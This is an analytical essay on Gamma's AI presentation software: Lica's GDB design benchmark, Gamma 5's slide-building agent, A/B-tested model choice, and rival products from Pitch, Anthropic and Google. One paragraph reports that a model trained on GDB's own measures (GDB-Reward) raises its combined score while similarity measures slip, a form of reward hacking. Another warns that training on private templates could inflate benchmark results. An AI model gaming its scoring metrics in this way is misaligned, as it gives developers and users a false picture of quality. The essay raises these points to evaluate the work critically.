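The main protection is other people's ability to run the tests. Lica published the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permanently allows people to use, change and share it as long as they follow its terms. Gamma can stop maintaining the project or delete the public page, but it can't cancel the permission for copies people already have. The tests also run in HELM, Stanford University's system for comparing language models, so researchers can produce scores without asking Lica or Gamma.

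Anyone can also check that a copy of the software is unaltered. The download page lists a fingerprint for each file, a long number calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. If two researchers' copies of version 0.2.1 have matching fingerprints, they have the same code.

The tests aren't final. Lica labels its groups of tests "v0" and plans to call them "v1.0" once it has frozen the definitions. Scores from different versions can be hard to compare. *A Typography Benchmark for Co-Creative Graphic-Design Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper released through the same code page, reports a best score of 29.9% for naming fonts. GDB's best was 23.7%, though both papers describe a set of 2,568 texts from 989 designs. The gap could come from a different selection of models or a change in the scoring. If Gamma's staff control the definitions, they should freeze them before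 testing any Gamma product.

The unreleased designs are harder to deal with. About 44% of LICA's layouts share a template with at least one other layout. If the 1,148 public layouts are typical, roughly 500 of them share a template with other layouts, many of which Lica has kept private. A Gamma model trained on the private files could learn the fonts and colours of those templates and then do well on the public tests, even if its developers had removed every test design from the training data. Outsiders couldn't detect this from the public code and data. Gamma would have to exclude every layout that shares a template with a test design, and let someone independent check that it had.

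Lica's own research raises another problem, because a model trained on GDB's measures, as in *GDB-Reward*, should score better on them whether or not people prefer its designs. For both image models in that study, the combined score rose while two of the three measures of similarity to the original fell slightly. As a precaution, the researchers also built a separate model to check whether a design still served its purpose. If Gamma adopts the method, its scores on the same eight measures will be weak evidence of quality. A fair test would need measures that Gamma hasn't trained on or judgments from designers who don't work for it.

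## Gamma 5 and the use of outside models, October to December 2026

On 6 October 2026 Gamma released Gamma 5, a rebuilt version of its software with a new editor, a more capable AI agent and many more visual styles. The main aim was to make presentations look less alike. Jon Noronha told Gillin that since early 2026 Gamma had heard more complaints about what he called "AI smell". People wanted to use AI without their audience noticing.

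Gamma had been working on this for at least a year. In August 2025, Noronha told Sequoia Capital that he wanted every Gamma document to feel "wildly different". Before the release, Gamma published an advertisement, *What AI Makes Presentations That Don't Look AI-Generated*, that promised slides with no "AI made this" tells. This promise is hard to reconcile with the complaints, although Noronha was talking about AI presentations in general, not just Gamma's.

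### Why the older presentations looked alike

Earlier versions of Gamma gave the AI model a fixed set of diagrams, layouts and themes to pick from and fill in. Gamma's designers, who at one time were four of its twelve employees, built these. For the garden slide, the model might have picked a layout with a background photo, a heading and a button. It couldn't have put the headline behind a leaf unless a designer had already made a layout that did so.

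This made slides hard to break, but it also meant that millions of people used the same parts. The problem gets worse if the model has favourites. Suppose it can choose from 40 opening layouts, but uses one of them a quarter of the time and the other 39 equally often. The chance that two presentations open with the same layout is then 0.25² + 39 × (0.75/39)², or about 1 in 13. Someone who sees ten presentations can compare 45 pairs, so they should expect three or four matches. (The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly an audience could learn to spot the pattern.)

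Users had also asked for more freedom to place and layer elements. In the discussion under Kochetova's request, *Freeform image placement & layering*, one user describes making a picture of a laptop in Gamma and wanting to lay an image of a website over it. The AI struggled, so the user finished in another program. In *Fixed-Canvas Mode for Absolute Positioning, Object Layering, and Strict Corporate Templates*, Чекалюк needed company graphics to overlap photos and asked for both free placement and master slides that the AI couldn't alter. These two features are in tension, because an AI that can put anything anywhere has more ways to break a company's design rules.

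### How Gamma 5 makes a presentation

A user can start with a sentence, a document, a PDF or an old presentation. The garden shop's owner might ask for five slides that tell suppliers about the spring sale. Before making any slides, the agent and the owner agree on an outline that includes the argument, the audience and the general look. Suppliers need dates and quantities, while shoppers need prices, and a mistake about the audience is much quicker to correct in an outline than in five finished slides. The agent can also suggest changes to suit the audience, but it has to rely mostly on what the user tells it about them.

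The agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment that isolates its programs from other systems, where it can search the web, generate images and handle files. According to Gamma's *Changelog*, it can also draw on Slack, Notion and more than 20 other tools, so the owner wouldn't have to copy the delivery dates out of a Slack conversation.

The biggest change is that the agent can now build each slide by writing its own code, drawing shapes and deciding where each one goes, instead of having to fill a ready-made layout. Noronha says this became possible because agentic models, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps, have improved so much. The agent could now put the garden headline on a slanted yellow strip that covers one corner of the photo, even if none of Gamma's designers had thought of that design.

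Gamma favours illustrations over AI-generated photos. Noronha argues that illustrations explain business and educational subjects well and avoid the distorted bodies and inconsistent lighting of many AI photos. A strangely shaped leaf that would look like a mistake in a photo can pass as a style in a drawing.

Free placement brings back the layout faults that Gamma's cards had largely prevented, so Gamma 5 checks for them automatically. One check looks for text that runs off the slide. Gamma hasn't explained how it works, but any program that has the text's position and size can do this with simple arithmetic. On a slide 1,920 pixels wide, a 960-pixel headline that starts 1,200 pixels from the left edge ends at 2,160, so its last 240 pixels are cut off.

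Gamma 5 also checks for awkwardly cropped images, which is harder. Suppose a gardener stands between pixel columns 100 and 500 of a photo, and the frame hides the first 240 columns. The slide then shows 260 of the gardener's 400 columns, or 65%. A program can calculate this percentage only after a model has located the gardener and identified the gardener as the main subject.

The agent also reviews its own output, which may catch faults that no simple rule covers. But a slide can pass all of these checks and still look like everyone else's. Gamma tries to address this by offering a wider choice of styles. Users can describe a look or upload an example, and Gamma's designers have used AI to help expand the library to thousands of templates.

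Finally, the user can edit the slides by hand or with the agent, which Gamma's *How do I edit my content with AI?* describes as separate modes. With the agent, the user can click on the headline, type "change Monday to Friday" and compare the slide before and after. Gamma says the agent changes only the selected element, which is the main benefit of a structured design, but gives no test results.

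The user has to accept or reject all the changes from one request together. If they ask for a new day and a green button and then dislike the green, they can't keep only the new day. They can ask for another colour, or ask for each change separately.

Some users don't want an agent to help with the content. Before Gamma 5 came out, Linneberg complained in *Please give new users access to the Classic Generation Experience* that Gamma was sending new users straight to the agent. Linneberg prepares the full text of a presentation with clients, who then want Gamma to design it without reinterpreting it. The older "Classic" generator let them control how the text was split into slides, and Linneberg found the agent less predictable. Gamma now advises these users to tell the agent to keep their text exactly as written. That may work, but it is a weaker guarantee than using a program that never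 rewrites the text.

### How Gamma chooses its models

Gamma 5 runs on more than 20 AI models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with several image generators. Gamma advertises that its agent uses the best model for each part of the job. It runs internal tests and experiments on its users to find out which model is best.

Noronha described this process to Sequoia Capital in August 2025, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-5. As he spoke, a colleague was connecting the new model to Gamma's software, and an A/B test against Claude and Gemini was due to start that afternoon. Gamma also runs automatic tests but relies more on its users. It asks them to rate the results, then measures how much they edit a presentation, whether they export or share it, and whether they start paying.

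At the time, Noronha thought Anthropic's Claude had the best taste, although older versions sometimes did better than newer ones. He attributed this to Anthropic's focus on coding. Gamma used Google's Gemini most because it was cheap for its quality. He had also found that models became less creative the longer they reasoned.

These findings are over a year old and may no longer hold. Gamma 5 depends on models that plan a task, work through it in steps and review the result, which is similar to the work that disappointed Noronha in 2025.

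Cost matters a lot in choosing a model because most of Gamma's users don't pay. Suppose one model satisfies 62% of users at 10 cents a presentation and another satisfies 60% at 2 cents. At a million presentations a day, the better model would cost an extra $80,000 a day, or about $29 million a year, which is more than a quarter of Gamma's annual recurring revenue in November 2025. Gamma could reasonably choose the slightly worse model, at least for free users.

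The measurements of user behaviour are useful because they come from people with real work to do, but most of them are ambiguous:

| What the user does | Encouraging explanation | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Edits very little | The first draft was good | The user gave up on it |
| Exports to PowerPoint | The presentation is ready | The user wants to fix it there |
| Shares the presentation | The user is happy to show it | The meeting starts in five minutes |
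| Starts paying | The result was worth money | The free credits ran out |

The last row could mislead Gamma badly. Gamma uses credits to limit how much people can do, so a model that used more credits per presentation might push more users into paying without making better slides. It helps to look at several measures together, because if users edit less, share more and give higher ratings, the new model is probably better.

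Payment is also slow to measure because so few people pay. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests in the previous section, detecting a rise in the share of users who pay from 1% to 1.1% requires 16 × 0.01 × 0.99/0.001², or about 158,000 users in each group. At 50,000 sign-ups a day, which Gamma reported after its 2023 relaunch, filling both groups would take about six days, plus the time people need to decide whether to pay.

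None of these measures would reliably detect "AI smell", because each records what one author does with one presentation, while sameness is visible only across many presentations, usually to the audience. The tests could have made the sameness worse. If 60% of authors prefer a dark opening slide and 40% a light one, the dark version wins the A/B test. If Gamma then gives everyone that version, more authors are satisfied with their own slides, but audiences keep seeing the same dark opening.

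Gamma could test directly how similar presentations are, and Lica's method of comparing the fonts in two layouts would be an easy start. Gamma could average the score over thousands of random pairs of presentations, and a rising average would show that they were becoming more alike. Gamma would also need to compare layouts and pictures, since two presentations can use different fonts and still have the same three boxes in a row.

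Gamma does have some information about audiences. Releasebot's *Gamma Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements to developers, shows that since July Gamma's API has been able to report how long each viewer spends on each card. The API can't report this for slides that someone shows in a meeting room or exports as a PDF. Viewing time is also hard to interpret, because people linger on confusing cards as well as interesting ones. Noronha hasn't named viewing time among the measures that Gamma uses to choose models.

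### What is known of Lica's part

There is no public evidence that Lica's team contributed to Gamma 5. Noronha attributes much of the rebuild to better general models. Neither Lica nor the research lab appears in Gamma's changelog for late November or its announcements to developers. This doesn't rule out a contribution, since companies rarely name individual teams in such notices.

A few features resemble Lica's research, such as the checks for overflowing text and the ability to change one element without changing the others. But almost any design program needs these, so Gamma would have had good reason to build them even without Lica.

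The lab also doesn't appear to have published or released anything under Gamma's name by early December 2026. The September paper on *GDB-Reward* came out under Lica's. Four months is a short time for a new research group, so the lack of papers isn't necessarily a bad sign.

Gamma 5 makes Lica's older work more useful to Gamma, because the new editor lets elements have fixed positions and overlap, as they do in LICA's designs. That weakens one reason to think Gamma wanted only Lica's people, though it isn't known whether Gamma uses the data or the rendering engine.

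### Does Gamma need its own research?

Gamma 5 is good evidence in favor of relying on other companies' models. In August 2025, Gamma's designers were still tuning the parts the AI could choose from. Fourteen months later, outside models could arrange a slide freely. If Gamma had spent that time training its own model to choose among the old parts, the new canvas would have made much of that work obsolete.

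Noronha had other reasons to avoid training. When Gamma tried fine-tuning, it seemed to make the models less intelligent. He also wanted prompts that worked with Claude, Gemini and GPT, so that Gamma could switch if one of them broke.

For similar reasons, Gamma rejected DSPy, a tool that improves prompts automatically. Noronha found that it optimised too narrowly for one combination of model and prompt, and he wanted prompts that designers and product managers could read and edit. *GDB-Reward* also tailors prompts to a particular image model, so Gamma may find it less attractive than its low training cost suggests.

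Because Gamma uses other companies' models, it has little control over what they get better at. In 2025 Noronha complained that AI companies cared mostly about coding and neglected visual work. Their focus on coding probably helped Gamma, because an agent can build a slide by writing code. But if a new model writes better code and has worse taste, as Noronha thought some versions of Claude did, Gamma can keep using the old one only until its maker withdraws it.

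Renting models also does little to set Gamma apart, because its competitors can rent the same ones. Pitch, which makes presentation software for business teams, promises first drafts that don't look "like every other AI deck". Gamma 5 addresses the same complaint. Pitch also lets users create interactive elements, such as tabs or a moving row of logos, from a written request. Gamma's agent can build interactive blocks in HTML, and the two features sound much alike even though both companies have an interest in making their products sound distinctive.

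Gamma's suppliers are a more serious threat because they now make presentations themselves. According to Sacra's *RIP AI Slides 2022-2026*, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to create PowerPoint files in October 2025, added Cowork, an agent that can build a presentation from files on the user's computer, in January 2026, and released Claude Design in April. *The slide who loved me* (Warnock, 2026) describes Claude Design as a tool that turns a plain English description into a polished presentation or prototype within minutes. Sacra adds that users can set up a design system, edit the result visually and export it to Figma or Canva, which covers much of what Gamma 5 does.

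Google entered the market in the same month as Claude's PowerPoint feature. Google's *Generate presentations in the Gemini app* (2025) announced that Gemini could make slides, with a theme and images, from a short request or an uploaded file. Users can export them to Google Slides, which Noronha had heard has about 500 million monthly users. Google can keep many of those people if its slides are good enough that they don't look for another program, even if Gamma's are better.

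As a supplier, Anthropic can also design a product around a new Claude model before Gamma has access to it, and it pays what the model costs to run, while Gamma pays the price Anthropic charges. But Anthropic and OpenAI bring Gamma customers, because people can create Gamma presentations from inside Claude and ChatGPT.

The best evidence that design research can still beat a general model comes from Canva. In September 2026, a model it developed with Tsinghua University was far better than GPT-5.5 at finding the elements in LICA's designs. Finding elements is a narrow task, very different from composing a slide, and general models may catch up on it, as they did with Gamma's layouts. Still, a company that needed to turn flat pictures into editable designs would have been better off with the specialised model that month.

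Gamma can do useful research without training its own model. It constantly has to judge new models, and a good set of tests stays useful as the models change. A private set of designs would be particularly useful for this, because AI companies couldn't train on it. Gamma therefore seems to have good reason to build its own tests, but much less reason to train its own large model. A small model for one specific job, such as finding the main subject of a photo before cropping it, could be worth training if no rented model did the job well at a low enough price.

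Some differences between presentation products don't depend on research or models. Pitch builds its first drafts from a customer's own approved templates, fonts and images, so two customers can get different-looking slides from the same AI. Gamma also offers brand controls and templates. A garden shop with its own photos and typeface can already use them to make its slides look less generic.

Ordinary engineering also matters. Much of Gamma's changelog concerns exports to PowerPoint, including fonts embedded in the file, tables that stay editable, and a fix for pictures that had appeared as a red X in Google Slides and Keynote. Warnock's article discusses why PowerPoint and the slide format have survived even though AI can now build a consultant's presentation in days instead of weeks. As long as colleagues and clients ask for PowerPoint files, Gamma can lose a customer over a broken export,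 no matter how original the design is.
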